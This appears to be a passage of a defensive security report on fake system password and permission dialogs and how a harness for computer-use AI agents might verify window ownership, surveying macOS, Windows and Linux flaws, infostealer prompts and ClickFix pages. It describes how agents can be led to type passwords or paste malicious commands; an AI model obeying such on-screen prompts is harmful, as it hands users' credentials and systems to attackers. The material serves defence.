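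*Can KDE officially implement the functions of xdotool and wmctrl tools* (silentdoer, 2023) asked for official support in KWin, and KDE closed the request as not a bug. GNOME's *Introduce a public Introspect API* suggests opening GetWindows to everyone, offering a version without window titles, or letting the user approve individual apps. The requester conceded that opening it to everyone might expose too much.

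GNOME's developers defend the restriction by arguing that a program should not be able to see what else the user has open. In a 2019 KDE discussion, Fabian Vogt argued that comparing executables provided no security, partly because an attacker can run the trusted program. Vogt (2019), in *Bypass wayland interface blacklisting*, then switched off the check in openSUSE's version of KWin, writing that it "isn't worth anything and it breaks some applications". Another KDE developer replied in the discussion that protecting against unsandboxed code was out of scope.

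As with isolation on X11, the restriction mainly protects against sandboxed apps, because an unsandboxed program can get around it by loading a KWin script or installing a GNOME extension. A compositor that supports security contexts can tell sandboxed clients from unsandboxed ones, so it could answer an ownership query from a harness and refuse one from a sandboxed game.

### GNOME, KDE and Sway in 2026

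| | GNOME (Mutter 51) | KDE Plasma (KWin 6.7) | Sway 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ext-foreign-toplevel-list | No | No | Yes |
| How a harness gets a PID and position | An extension the user installs | A KWin script | Sway's socket |
| Security contexts | Not as of late 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Layer-shell for ordinary clients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who draws administrator prompts | The compositor | A separate KDE program | A program the user chooses |

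KDE and Sway make it easier to look up a window's owner, but also easier to cover a genuine dialog. GNOME restricts both more. Without an extension, a harness on GNOME has to report the owner of most windows as unknown. One agent driver similarly labels window identity on Wayland as unproven.

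## Attacks shown by researchers: borrowing a trusted program's identity

Even when a harness can look up a window's owner, this exposes only some imitations. Suppose an agent is installing a printer driver when a prompt appears: "Enter your password to continue the installation." The attacker wants the password or the administrator rights it unlocks. The prompt can reach the screen in six ways, and it can look the same in all of them. The table assumes the harness finds the right window, gets the correct PID, and types before anything changes.

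| Source of the prompt | What the ownership check finds | Who benefits if the agent complies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page draws it | The browser | The web page gets the password | Works |
| An unknown program draws it | A program the harness doesn't recognize | That program gets the password | Works |
| A signed but unrelated program draws it | A valid signature from some other developer | That program gets the password | Works if the policy names particular programs, misleads if it accepts any valid signature |
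| The system draws it with the attacker's text | A system component | The attacker's program gets the password | Misleads |
| The system draws a real administrator prompt that the attacker triggered | A system component | The system gets the password, the attacker gets the rights | Correct but insufficient |
| Attacker's code inside a trusted program draws it | The trusted program | The attacker's code gets the password | Misleads |

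### Web pages and lookalike programs

A web page's copy of a system prompt stays inside the browser's window, so looking up the window's owner returns the browser. This is true even of a browser-in-the-browser attack, in which the page draws a pop-up window with an address bar that shows a trusted site.

That result helps only if the harness knows what the prompt is supposed to be. The harness doesn't interpret the screenshot, and the model may describe the prompt as a website's login form, which a browser should own. It is safer to base the policy on the secret, so that the harness holds the computer's password and releases it only into windows of the few programs that should ever receive it. The browser then won't get the password, however the model describes the prompt.

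The lookup also can't tell one web page from another. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.5* (2025) lists a Safari flaw, CVE-2025-31266, that let a website fake the domain name in the title of a pop-up window. Apple fixed it by changing how Safari shortens domain names. Safari owns the pop-up whichever site opens it, so a harness has to get the page's address from the browser.

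An unknown program is the easiest case, because the check finds a file that isn't on the harness's list. Signed but unrelated programs need more care. Forshaw wrote for Project Zero that getting a code-signing certificate "isn't as big of a challenge as it seems". He also found that Windows 11 by default lets a user without administrator rights install signed app packages, whose files go into a protected folder inside Program Files. An attacker's program could therefore have a valid signature and sit in a folder that ordinary programs can't write to, and a harness might rely on both conditions. Microsoft now excludes that folder when it decides which programs may have UI Access. A harness should exclude it too, or list the packages it expects to find there.

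### The Windows password prompt that any program can open

Windows has a standard dialog for programs that need a user name and password, for example to sign in to a remote computer. A program can open it without special rights by calling CredUIPromptForWindowsCredentials. Windows draws the dialog with the heading and message the program supplies, and the function gives the program what the user entered. In the example, a malicious program would supply the sentence about the installation and receive the password.

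Microsoft has no flaw to fix here, because the function exists to give credentials to the program that asks for them.

On Windows 10 and 11, the credential dialog normally belongs to a Microsoft program called CredentialUIBroker. An older function draws its dialog inside the requesting program, so looking up the process that owns the window identifies the attacker's program. The same lookup on the newer dialog gives a harness less information about which program requested it. The requesting program can choose whether to attach the dialog to a parent window, so the parent isn't reliable evidence either.

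An administrator can turn on a policy that requires a trusted path for entering Windows credentials. The user then has to press Ctrl+Alt+Del and type on the secure desktop. This makes the dialog harder to imitate, but the program that requested the password still receives it. The policy also prevents the agent from reaching the dialog.

Windows can therefore show two genuine dialogs that ask for the same password but handle it differently. The administrator prompt uses the password to approve an operation without passing it to the program that asked, while the credential dialog gives it to that program. A policy that accepts any password prompt from Microsoft would treat the two alike, so a harness should never type the computer's password into a CredentialUIBroker window. The same rule should apply to UserNotificationCenter alerts on macOS.

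### CVE-2025-31250: consent for a different app

On macOS, a system called Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC) manages privacy permissions. A background service receives each request, shows the prompt and records the user's answer. Noah Gregory discovered that a program could make this service show one app's name in the prompt but record the user's consent for another, a flaw he explains in *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* (wts.dev).

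The app that sent the request, the app named in the prompt, and the app that received the permission could be three different apps. A malicious app could request microphone access, have the prompt show the name Voice Memos, and receive the access itself.

The request described the app in two fields. The service took the displayed name from one field and recorded the permission under the other, without checking that both referred to the same app. Only the request type for permissions that involve a second app, such as permission to control it, had this defect. But the service also accepted these requests when the entry for the second app was empty, so the flaw also affected the microphone, camera and several other permissions.

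An ownership check would have confirmed that the prompt was a genuine Apple prompt. Checking the app named in it wouldn't have helped either, because the real Voice Memos was intact. macOS ignores most software clicks on privacy prompts, so an agent would normally have had to leave the answer to a person, who would have seen the wrong app name.

The attack still needed somebody to click "Allow", so timing mattered. Gregory pointed out that a Mac app can often see which app is in front. A malicious app could wait for the user to open Voice Memos and then trigger the prompt. An agent that opens Voice Memos during a task provides the same opportunity.

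The most serious use Gregory described was a prompt that read "System Settings would like to administer your computer". An attacker who got that permission and also had root access could have pointed macOS at a false database of permissions. He tried the database change by hand but didn't build the complete attack.

Apple fixed the flaw in macOS 15.5 in May 2025 and credited Gregory. *CVE-2025-31250* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as medium, at 5.5 out of 10. Apple described it only as "an information disclosure issue", without mentioning that the prompts could show a false name. After brief tests of the updated system, Gregory concluded that the service now silently drops such requests.

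Apple released macOS 13.7.6 and 14.7.6 on the same day without the fix. Gregory got his attack to work on 14.7.6, and Apple confirmed to him that it wouldn't patch the older versions.

A harness could have learned which app received the permission only from the recorded answer. Gregory notes that Apple had recently updated Endpoint Security, its framework for security software, to send notifications when the permission database changes. Objective-See published a project that monitors these events. It can show which app received a permission, but only after somebody has granted it.

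### A trusted app with a different program inside

Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026) shows that a program running as the user can replace the main executable of an app that the user downloaded from the web. The replacement needs no password, and macOS gives no warning when the app next starts. The app's name and icon stay the same, so a genuine TCC prompt can show the trusted app's name even though there is no flaw in how TCC handles requests.

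Mysk demonstrated this on the messaging app Signal and found the same behavior with Slack, Brave Browser, Visual Studio Code and others. The behavior affected macOS 26.0 to 26.5.2 and the first four betas of macOS 27. The attack works only if the user has opened the app at least once, because macOS checks the whole app before its first launch. Mac App Store apps are not exposed in this way because root owns their files.

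The replacement executable has only an ad hoc signature, so it doesn't inherit the permissions the user gave to Signal. When it tries to open the user's Desktop folder, macOS shows a genuine permission prompt with Signal's name and icon.

An Apple program again owns the prompt, but this time a second check can help. The harness can find the running process of the app named in the prompt and test its signature against a requirement that includes the developer's team identifier. Mysk's replacement would fail this test, although Voice Memos would have passed it in Gregory's attack. The harness has to run the test while the prompt is open, because the replacement can quit afterwards and restart the real app. Checking only the app's location or bundle identifier would miss the attack, which changes neither.

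Mysk's replacement also requested the encryption key that Signal stores in the Keychain, the macOS password store. macOS normally asks for the user's password before it lets an unfamiliar program read such an item. A harness may be able to type into the password prompt, so an agent could release the key without a person seeing the prompt.

Mysk reported the problem on June 4, 2026, and Apple closed the report on July 14 without planning a fix. Apple gave several reasons:

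- The attacker must already be running code as the user, and can replace only apps which that user owns.
- The replacement doesn't get the original app's permissions, so the user has to approve new prompts.
- Persuading a user to approve a prompt is social engineering and doesn't bypass TCC.
- Gatekeeper, the macOS check on downloaded apps, is meant to assess an app before its first launch. It isn't meant to protect files that the user owns and later changes.

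Mysk agrees that the attack bypasses neither Gatekeeper nor TCC. Mysk and Apple disagree about whether a user has really consented when the prompt shows the name of the wrong program. Apple's reasoning fits its own definition of a bypass, but the name and icon are the main evidence a person has when answering the prompt, and in this attack both are wrong. Mysk wants macOS to check a changed app's signature again before launching it, and to show in the prompt who signed the executable requesting access. If Apple adopted the second proposal, users could see the signer in the prompt, which a harness now has to look up.

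### Code inside trusted programs

Mysk's attack replaces the trusted program. Code injection instead adds the attacker's code to the trusted program while it runs, so the program's PID and file don't change, and it may still pass a signature check.

macOS normally prevents one program from putting code into another, but app developers can turn off parts of this protection. CERT Polska (2025), Poland's computer emergency response team, classed one such setting as a vulnerability. The setting lets another program attach to the app as a debugger without an administrator's approval. Debian's *CVE-2025-4081* covers a similar problem in the video editor DaVinci Resolve, which an attacker could start with an altered code library.

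In both cases the injected code can use the permissions the user has already given the app. For any other permission, macOS asks the user, and CERT Polska warns that the prompt shows the vulnerable app's name, which can disguise the attacker's purpose.

An app's code signature covers the settings that weaken the app's protection. A harness can read these settings and refuse to type a password into an app that permits debugging or accepts libraries from other developers. Some legitimate apps need these settings, for example to load plug-ins, so the rule would sometimes stop a harmless task.

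Regula (2021) stated in *20 Plus Ways to Bypass Your macOS Privacy Mechanisms* that, with some exceptions, attackers can't inject code into apps signed by Apple. He also showed that a malicious plug-in for the macOS audio service could give an attacker full control over TCC.

A more recent flaw, CVE-2025-43530, abused the trust that macOS places in Apple-signed accessibility components such as the VoiceOver screen reader. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-51019* (2025), the attack exploited the gap between macOS checking something and using it. Underhill (2026), in *macOS Flaw Enables Silent Bypass of Apple Privacy Controls*, reports that attackers could access sensitive data without the user's consent. Apple fixed the flaw in macOS 26.2, 15.7.3 and 14.8.3. A policy that accepts every Apple-signed program has to allow for such flaws.

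On Windows, malware can often inject code into another program without exploiting a flaw, because programs at the same integrity level can usually change each other's memory. If malware is running as the user outside a sandbox, a window's ownership by an ordinary desktop program is therefore weak evidence that the window can be trusted. Injecting code into an elevated program takes administrator rights or a security bypass.

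### Nine bypasses of Administrator Protection

Under UAC, an administrator's ordinary and elevated programs usually share one account, so malware can change a file or setting that an elevated program will later load. Windows 7 also began to elevate selected Microsoft programs without a prompt, and attackers found ways to repurpose them. Forshaw reports in a Google Project Zero article that UACMe, a public collection, lists 81 techniques for bypassing UAC, some of which still work on the latest Windows 11.

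Administrator Protection is Microsoft's attempt to remove these weaknesses. When a user approves an operation, Windows runs the program under a separate hidden administrator account and discards the rights when the program ends. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, the user has to approve every operation, normally through Windows Hello, which accepts a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), an early post on Microsoft's security blog, gave the main aim as "a strong security boundary" between elevated and ordinary programs.

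Microsoft asked Forshaw to examine the feature before its release. He found nine ways to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Some were old UAC bypasses with public test code, and others came from new mistakes.

Five of the nine involved UI Access. Programs with this permission start without a prompt and, on an administrator's desktop, run at High integrity. In the feature's original design they still ran under the user's ordinary account, so they read settings that malware could edit.

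The On-Screen Keyboard, for example, found one of its code libraries through a setting in the user's part of the registry. Forshaw changed the setting, and the keyboard loaded his library. Once inside the keyboard, his code could use hooks to enter elevated programs, even those whose windows never appeared on the screen.

A harness that looked up the owner of the On-Screen Keyboard's window during this attack would have found a Microsoft-signed program in a Windows system folder. It would also have found the expected owner for the windows of any elevated program that the attacker had put code into. A longer list of approved programs wouldn't help, because the attacker's code is inside an approved program.

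One of the other four bypasses combined five Windows behaviors, none of them clearly a bug. Windows keeps a separate table of drive letters for each sign-in session and creates it on first use. Under Administrator Protection, each elevated program got a new session, so an attacker could create the table first and point drive C somewhere else. The elevated program would then load the attacker's files as if they were part of Windows.

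Forshaw had known about this behavior for many years but had never found a practical way to exploit it under UAC. He wrote that "there was no point reporting it" because UAC was not a security boundary. The flaw was therefore still in Windows when Microsoft added a feature that made it exploitable.

Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the feature's first release and the others in later security bulletins. The main change to UI Access is that its programs now run with a restricted copy of the hidden account's rights, so they no longer share settings with the user's ordinary programs. Forshaw warns that anyone who can run code at High integrity can still use UI Access to bypass Administrator Protection.

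The fixes don't stop attackers from triggering genuine prompts, which Forshaw didn't count as a bypass. He adds that the program shown in a prompt doesn't necessarily match the operation that will follow. For example, a Microsoft program can appear in the prompt and then do work for an attacker. Forshaw expects malware to keep getting administrator rights by forcing users to accept prompts.

With Administrator Protection on, Windows can record each approved or refused request, including the application's name and path. A harness or an administrator could use these records to investigate an unexpected approval, but like the macOS permission events, they come too late to prevent one.

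### What Microsoft fixes, and whether the feature is on

Microsoft first released Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025. By December 1 it had disabled the feature because of a compatibility problem, which Forshaw thought was unlikely to be related to his findings.

In June 2026 Microsoft fixed another bypass, CVE-2026-42829. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in a security firm's database, rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. An attacker needed an ordinary account on the computer but no action by the user. The flaw affected Windows 11 versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1, and Microsoft knew of no attacks that used it. The published description gives the cause only as "improper access control", so it is unclear whether UI Access was involved again.

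The feature began to return, off by default, on August 27, 2026, according to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). The German trade magazine IT-Administrator reports in *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren* that later monthly updates brought it to all devices, still off by default. Microsoft's security baselines, the settings it recommends to organizations, turn it on.

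Microsoft has confirmed that the feature can also prevent users without administrator rights from connecting by Remote Desktop to a computer that has it enabled. Its documentation advises against the feature on computers that need Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, and these include many computers on which developers build and test agents. A harness should assume that ordinary UAC applies unless it has checked the setting.

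Microsoft's policy on fixing bypasses depends on how it classifies a protection. It generally fixes serious flaws in security boundaries, which separate code and data with different levels of trust. Security features build on these boundaries to protect against particular threats, and Microsoft intends to fix flaws in some of them, where no accepted design limitation prevents the feature from reaching its goal. UAC is a security feature, but Microsoft doesn't prioritize fixing its bypasses.

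Before the August release, Microsoft described Administrator Protection as "a new security boundary with support to fix any reported security bugs". In August, Microsoft wrote that it "is not classified as a formal security boundary". The new wording doesn't rule out fixes like the June one, which Microsoft issued for what it called a security feature bypass. But it weakens the earlier promise, so a harness developer can't assume that Microsoft will treat the next bypass as a security flaw.

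Forshaw assessed Administrator Protection before that change. He thought Microsoft had not been bold enough, because building on UAC carried over almost 20 years of unfixed bypasses. He would have preferred a system that grants particular rights for particular tasks, as `sudo` can on Linux. He still considered Administrator Protection an improvement, "assuming it becomes enabled by default", which has not happened.

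He advises against ever using Windows from an administrator account, with any version of UAC. An agent can follow this advice if the user gives it a standard account and no administrator's password. It then can't approve an elevation request by clicking "Yes", and a fake prompt can't get the password from it.

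## Fake system dialogs in malware found in use

Malware found in use is usually simpler than the attacks researchers build. It opens a window that looks roughly like a system dialog and waits for the user to type a password. Many recent reports concern infostealers, which collect passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and send them to an attacker.

### The AppleScript password dialog

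Atomic Stealer, also called AMOS, is a Mac infostealer that its developers rent to other criminals. It gets the login password with AppleScript's `display dialog` command, which opens a window with any title, message and icon the script chooses, can hide what the user types, and returns the text to the script. Other Mac infostealers, including MacSync, use the same command.

Several analysts have published the wording of these dialogs. russianpanda95 (2024), in *Case Study*, and syrion89, in *Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS) Analysis*, took apart earlier samples. Redondo Castro (2026), in *Catching macOS Stealers in the Wild*, examined malware from an infected computer. CIS's *MacSync Stealer Campaign Impacting U.S. SLTT macOS Users* covers a confirmed infection reported by a US state or local government organization. (CIS is the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit.)

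| Analyst and malware | Title | Message | Icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| russianpanda95, an infostealer | System Preferences | "macOS needs to access System settings" | Not reported |
| syrion89, Atomic Stealer | Application wants to install helper | "Required Application Helper. Please enter passphrase for" the user | Caution sign |
| Redondo Castro, probably Atomic Stealer | System Helper Installation | "Required Application Helper. Please enter device password to continue." | Caution sign |
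| CIS, MacSync | Not reported | "Required Application Helper. Please enter password for continue." | A genuine macOS icon |

These dialogs are careless copies. The MacSync message has a grammatical mistake, and the 2024 sample uses the old name for System Settings. The last three also lack the Cancel button that a genuine administrator prompt has. Some attackers take more care with the icon. For example, the sample in Netskope's *macOS ClickFix Campaign* (2026) loads the real lock icon from the Mac's own files.

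The malware checks the password as soon as the user enters it, by running `dscl`, a macOS command-line tool for looking up accounts, with the option `-authonly`, the username and the password. If the check fails, the dialog comes back. The dialog that Netskope analyzed closes after 150 seconds without an answer, but the script opens it again.

A harness can't test a suspicious dialog by typing a wrong password first, because a fake one will reject it just as a genuine one would. A harness that refuses to type also needs a way to stop the task and tell the user, because the dialog will keep returning and the model may keep trying to get past it.

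### Why the window has an Apple signature

The fake password prompt's window belongs to osascript, Apple's program for running AppleScript, according to North Pole Security's *Block Fake Password Prompts via osascript*. A harness that accepts any Apple signature will type the password into it, while one that requires the window to belong to SecurityAgent will refuse.

The script can also tell another application to show the dialog. One of North Pole Security's test commands makes Finder show it, so Finder should own the dialog. macOS normally asks the user before it lets one program control another, but a policy that trusted Finder with passwords would still be a mistake.

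North Pole Security offers companies a rule that blocks osascript when its command line contains `display dialog` along with a hidden text field or the word "password". Microsoft describes a Mac campaign that pipes its script from the attacker's server straight into osascript, so the rule would have nothing to match on the command line. An ownership check avoids this problem because osascript owns the dialog however the script arrives.

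Refusing to type into any osascript window has a small drawback, because some companies' IT scripts legitimately ask for passwords this way. North Pole Security recommends rewriting those scripts to use the genuine macOS prompt.

### What the password is for

The login password unlocks the other passwords stored in the Keychain, and on an administrator's account it also lets the malware run commands as root. Iru's *Atomic Stealer (AMOS) Returns* describes a sample from March 2026 that used the password to install a backdoor, which lets the attacker control the computer remotely. The backdoor's launcher starts with the computer and runs as root.

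The same sample replaced the cryptocurrency apps Ledger Wallet, Trezor Suite and Exodus with imitations that ask for the wallet's password and its seed phrase, the list of words that gives access to the money. Each imitation has the name and location of the app it replaced, so a harness that checked only those would accept it. A harness that also checked the developer's team identifier would reject it, because the imitations have only ad hoc signatures. Mysk's demonstration with Signal depended on the same mismatch between an app's name and its signature.

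### Two Windows Security dialogs

The security company ESET found two fake "Windows Security" dialogs in a spying campaign that ran from September 2024 to March 2025. Nearly all the targets were organizations in Israel. ESET attributes the campaign to MuddyWater, a group aligned with Iran.

The first dialog comes from the MuddyViper backdoor. The attacker sends a command to show it and sets how long it stays open. ESET doesn't say how MuddyViper draws the window. If MuddyViper creates it directly, the owner is whichever process the backdoor is running in, which could be a legitimate program. ESET observed MuddyViper only in memory, where a separate loader had put it. Some copies of the loader were libraries named after genuine Windows ones, such as `msi.dll`, and attackers often use such names to make a legitimate program load their code. If that happened here, an agent checking ownership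 would find the legitimate program, and its valid signature would prove little. A short list of programs allowed to ask for the Windows password would probably still exclude it.

The second comes from LP-Notes, a program that only steals passwords. It calls CredUIPromptForWindowsCredentials, which opens a genuine credential dialog for any program, so the dialog's owner should normally be Microsoft's CredentialUIBroker. That one call is enough to get past a harness that trusts Microsoft's signature. LP-Notes then tries to log on with the password to check that it works.

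### A fake lock screen and a real prompt

SynkLoader, which the security firm Expel discovered in 2026, shows a fake Windows lock screen. Expel researcher Marcus Hutchins dated its first distribution to around July 28, according to CyberInsider. The fake screen shows the user's real name and a Windows lock-screen background, according to Gridinsoft's *SynkLoader Malware Uses a Fake Windows Lock Screen to Steal Passwords*.

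Neither account identifies the process that owns the window. SynkLoader has parts written in Python, PowerShell, C# and C++, so the owner could be the malware's own program or a signed tool such as PowerShell. It should not be the Windows component that handles sign-in, and a harness that checked for that component would refuse to enter the password. The harness's own screenshot is simpler evidence. Windows normally asks for the sign-in password on the secure desktop, which ordinary screenshots don't capture, so a lock screen with a password field in the screenshot is suspect whichever process owns the window.

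JackFix uses a genuine Windows prompt. A web page persuades the user to run a command, which starts a script that repeatedly requests administrator rights until the user agrees, according to Red Sky Alliance. The script then sets Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain items and installs up to eight other malicious programs.

An ownership check would correctly identify Windows as the prompt's owner. By default the prompt appears on the secure desktop, where the agent can't approve it, but a person at the computer can, and may do so just to stop the prompting. This is another reason to use a standard account, as Forshaw advises.

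### The ATT&CK list and Linux

*Input Capture* (2020), an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, ATT&CK, covers programs that imitate system prompts to collect passwords. The May 2026 version lists 17 examples, at least nine of them on Macs. The list is incomplete, since it omits Atomic Stealer.

Most of the list's descriptions are a single sentence that doesn't identify the window's owner. An exception is the entry for XCSSET, a family of Mac malware that shows its password dialog through a program inside Apple's Safari application. A check for any Apple signature might accept that window, but a check that the owner is SecurityAgent would reject it. The LP-Notes entry mentions a fake dialog but not the Windows function used to show it, so the list probably understates how often malware gets a trusted program to draw its prompt.

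Two of the Windows examples, Metamorfo and Mispadu, cover a bank's website with their own forms or full-screen images. An ownership check works well against these because the window at the click point should belong to the malware, not the browser.

ATT&CK advises defenders to look for password prompts from script interpreters with an unusual parent (the process that started them). A harness could add this to its check, but a process can't be traced to its parent once the parent has exited. The MacSync script that CIS analyzed, for example, detaches itself from Terminal before it shows the dialog.

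ATT&CK lists Linux as an affected system and says attackers may open password dialogs from shell scripts, but none of its 17 descriptions includes a Linux case. Neither do the analysts' reports on infostealers and ClickFix. The closest example is a demonstration in Embrace The Red's *Spoofing credential dialogs on macOS, Linux and Windows*. Its author, an authorized tester, used zenity, a common tool that shows dialogs for shell scripts, to display "Ubuntu Update needs your password". He remarks that such testing rarely involves Linux desktops, which may also be why there is little malware of this kind.

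On X11, an ownership check would find zenity, a genuine program in a folder only root can change. Much like osascript on the Mac, the file is trustworthy, but whoever runs it chooses the dialog's text and where the password goes. A harness should therefore never type the computer's password into a zenity window.

### ClickFix: web pages that tell the user to run a command

Many of the Mac infections begin with ClickFix. A web page shows what looks like a security check, an update or a repair guide, with instructions to paste a command into a system tool. Because the visitor runs the malware, the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the browser. The Hacker News (2025) reports that, by Microsoft's count, attackers got in this way in 47% of the attacks it recorded, more than by any other method. The figure doesn't measure how many visitors followed the instructions.

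In August, Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign in which compromised websites showed a fake Cloudflare "Verify you are human" check. When the visitor interacted with it, the page copied a PowerShell command to the clipboard and gave instructions for pasting it. The command printed reassuring messages about Cloudflare in the terminal while it ran.

Suppose an agent follows such a page. An ownership check would give these results:

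| Step | Owner of the window | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent clicks the fake check | The browser | Correct, and a real Cloudflare check would also belong to the browser |
| It opens the Run box or a terminal | Explorer or the terminal program | Correct |
| It pastes the command and presses Enter | The same | Correct |

An agent can still install malware when the harness verifies every window. Checking a window's owner helps only if the page imitates something that doesn't belong in a browser, as some pages do. Help Net Security's *Fake “Windows Update” screen fuels new wave of ClickFix attacks* reports that the security firm Huntress found ClickFix pages that switch the browser to full screen and show a copy of the Windows Update screen. JackFix uses a similar image. A harness could reject such a screen because the browser owns it, but only if the model first identified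 it as a supposed Windows Update screen.

According to Fixed Intel, the security firm Jamf found another variant in which websites open Script Editor, Apple's tool for writing AppleScript, with the attacker's code already filled in. The window belongs to a genuine Apple program, but a web page supplied its contents.

A harness needs a rule about the action here, and checking which process owns the target window can help it apply that rule. If the window belongs to a terminal, the Run box or Script Editor, the harness can refuse to paste text that a web page put on the clipboard, or ask the user first. The rule would also have to cover typing, since the model can read a command from the page and type it.

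In macOS 26.4, Apple added a similar safeguard to Terminal, which blocks some pastes and displays a warning that begins "Possible malware, Paste blocked". Microsoft describes this as a check on pasting, so an agent that types a command, or passes it to a tool that runs commands without opening Terminal, may not see the warning.

### What analysts don't see

Some attackers now try to hide their malware from analysts, who can describe only what they catch. Microsoft (2026) tracked a ClickFix campaign that targeted Macs through more than 250 web addresses. At first, every visitor received the malicious page. Later the sites checked each visitor's browser, screen, graphics hardware and signs of automation, and showed the page mainly to visitors who appeared to be using a real Mac. Others got a blank page or a harmless decoy. The Atomic Stealer sample that Iru analyzed also stops if it detects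 that it is running in a virtual machine.

These filters also affect agents, though the reports don't suggest that anyone designed them to. An agent in a virtual machine might be served the decoy, or might run malware that then exits. An agent operating the user's own browser on a real Mac would probably look like a person and get the full attack.

The reports also contain little evidence of how often the dialogs work. CIS says its blocking service stopped more than 2.5 million address lookups connected with the MacSync campaign, but one computer can make many lookups, and a lookup doesn't show that anyone typed a password. A dialog that repeats until it gets the right password may succeed often, but none of the analysts measured this.

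### Plain lookalikes and borrowed identities

In these cases, a plain lookalike was usually enough. The makers of the AppleScript dialogs did not try to make SecurityAgent own the window. They used osascript, which is signed by Apple, and CIS links that choice to evading security software. LP-Notes, XCSSET and the Script Editor pages went further and put the attacker's request inside a trusted program's window, while JackFix relied on a real prompt. These reports aren't a representative sample, so they don't support a percentage estimate.

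The reported attacks targeted people, who can't normally see which process owns a window, so attackers had little reason to care about the owner. If harnesses start to check ownership, attackers will have a reason to change it, and LP-Notes shows that on Windows the change can be as small as calling a different function. A check against a short list of named programs would stop most of the password dialogs that analysts have described so far, but a check that accepts any valid signature from Apple or Microsoft would already fail against Atomic Stealer and LP-Notes.

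## Window labels made for people, and experiments on whether people notice them

Most of the malware described so far depends on people being unable to see which program opened a dialog. A few operating systems try to show this by marking each window with its origin, in a place that applications can't draw on. Their designers had to work out what an application can still forge when it controls every pixel inside its own window, and a harness faces the same problem. Experiments show how often people fail to notice that a cue is missing or wrong.

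### EROS and Nitpicker

EROS was a research operating system in which a program could use only the objects for which it held a capability, a protected token that grants access. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) describes a display server of under 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth the size of earlier trusted window systems. Its designers kept it small so that reviewers could check all of it.

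The user has to trust the display server, the shell that starts other programs, and a few programs that handle logins, passwords and encryption key passphrases. Any other program may be hostile. Each application draws into its own memory, and the server copies the result to the screen. An application can't read or draw in another application's window, so it can't repaint a genuine dialog as an X11 program can.

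The server draws every border and title bar itself, in a font built into its code. If an application could choose the font, it could change what a title appeared to say.

Even so, Shapiro and colleagues concede that an application can forge any label the server puts on a border by drawing a smaller window, with a border and title, inside its own. If the server dims inactive windows, the application can dim the area around its fake window in the same way.

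The active window's border is bright because people notice dimming more easily on a bright color. An application can imitate the dimming on its own contents but not on its real border, so anyone who looks at the border can spot the imitation. The server also reserves a band at the bottom of the screen for labels. When a trusted program such as the password prompt is active, the server tints all other windows red and marks the band.

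A full-screen application could still imitate nearly everything above that band, including the red tint and a second band just above the real one. A harness would be harder to fool than a person, because it could read the label at fixed coordinates where no application can draw. But it would have to be one of the trusted programs to take screenshots of other programs.

Nobody has established whether people would notice the band. In the paper's only usability test, which was tongue-in-cheek, a four-year-old relative of one of the researchers drew a picture with a paint program.

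EROS also reduces the number of dialogs in which the label matters. An application that needs a password checked starts a trusted program, which asks the user and returns only whether the password was correct. The Windows credential dialog gives the password to the program that opened it. An application on EROS gains nothing by faking a "Save As" dialog, because it has no capability for the user's files.

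Norman Feske and Christian Helmuth presented a similar system, Nitpicker, in 2005. According to *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012), it dims every window except the one in use and labels windows clearly. The trusted part is again the program that controls the screen, and applications can't remove its labels. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues object that an application able to imitate a whole window can imitate the label too. A reserved area of the screen avoids this problem if the user knows where to look. Most proposals for secure interfaces include one, according to *On the Usability of Secure GUIs* (Filyanov, Nas and colleagues).

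### The colored frames of Qubes OS

Qubes, which gives each group of programs its own virtual machine and X server, calls these machines qubes. A user might have one for banking and another for untrusted websites. A privileged virtual machine, dom0, normally runs the desktop. Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization* explains how a window gets its label:

1. A program opens a window on its qube's own X server.
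2. A helper in the qube reports the window to a program in dom0 called the GUI daemon. Each qube has its own daemon.
3. The daemon creates a matching window in dom0 and fills it from the qube's memory. The system checks that the memory belongs to that qube.
4. Software in dom0 draws a colored frame around the window and puts the qube's name in brackets at the start of the title.

Each qube gets its frame color when the user creates it. Menus and similar windows have no title bar, so the daemon draws a two-pixel colored frame inside them. A program still chooses the text after the qube's name in its window title. If a program in a qube named "untrusted" called its window "[banking] Password", the user would see "[untrusted] [banking] Password".

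The user has to trust dom0 and the software that separates the virtual machines. The frame identifies only the qube, so a malicious program inside the banking qube gets the same frame as the bank's website. Shapiro and colleagues made a similar criticism of earlier high-security workstations, whose designers paid almost no attention to hostile programs within a single compartment, such as a script that imitates a password prompt.

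Qubes OS's *How to enter fullscreen mode* explains that a qube can't fill the whole screen by default because it could then make it look as if full-screen mode had ended, by drawing an imitation desktop with windows that seem to belong to other qubes. Users can allow full-screen mode for selected qubes, but they then have to check for imitations with a key combination that dom0 handles, such as Alt+Tab. The qube never receives those keys, so it can't fake the response. Users can also make a window fill the screen through dom0's menu, which the documentation describes as safe because the qube can't trigger this.

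### When the frames failed

Qubes developers have had to repair the frames several times. Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin #39* (2018) reported that a qube could produce a window with white borders instead of its own color. Qubes OS's *QSB 072* (2021) reported later flaws that let a qube open windows with no frame. In the attack it describes, an untrusted qube draws a passphrase prompt and paints a frame in a more trusted color along its inside edge. Because the window has no real frame, the user might believe the painted one.

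Qubes OS's *QSB-073* (2021) describes a timing flaw. A program can tell the window manager to leave a window alone, as programs do for menus. If the program did this just before the window appeared, some window managers mishandled the window, moving or resizing it without the daemon's usual checks. A malicious program could try to use this flaw to push its window's frame off the screen.

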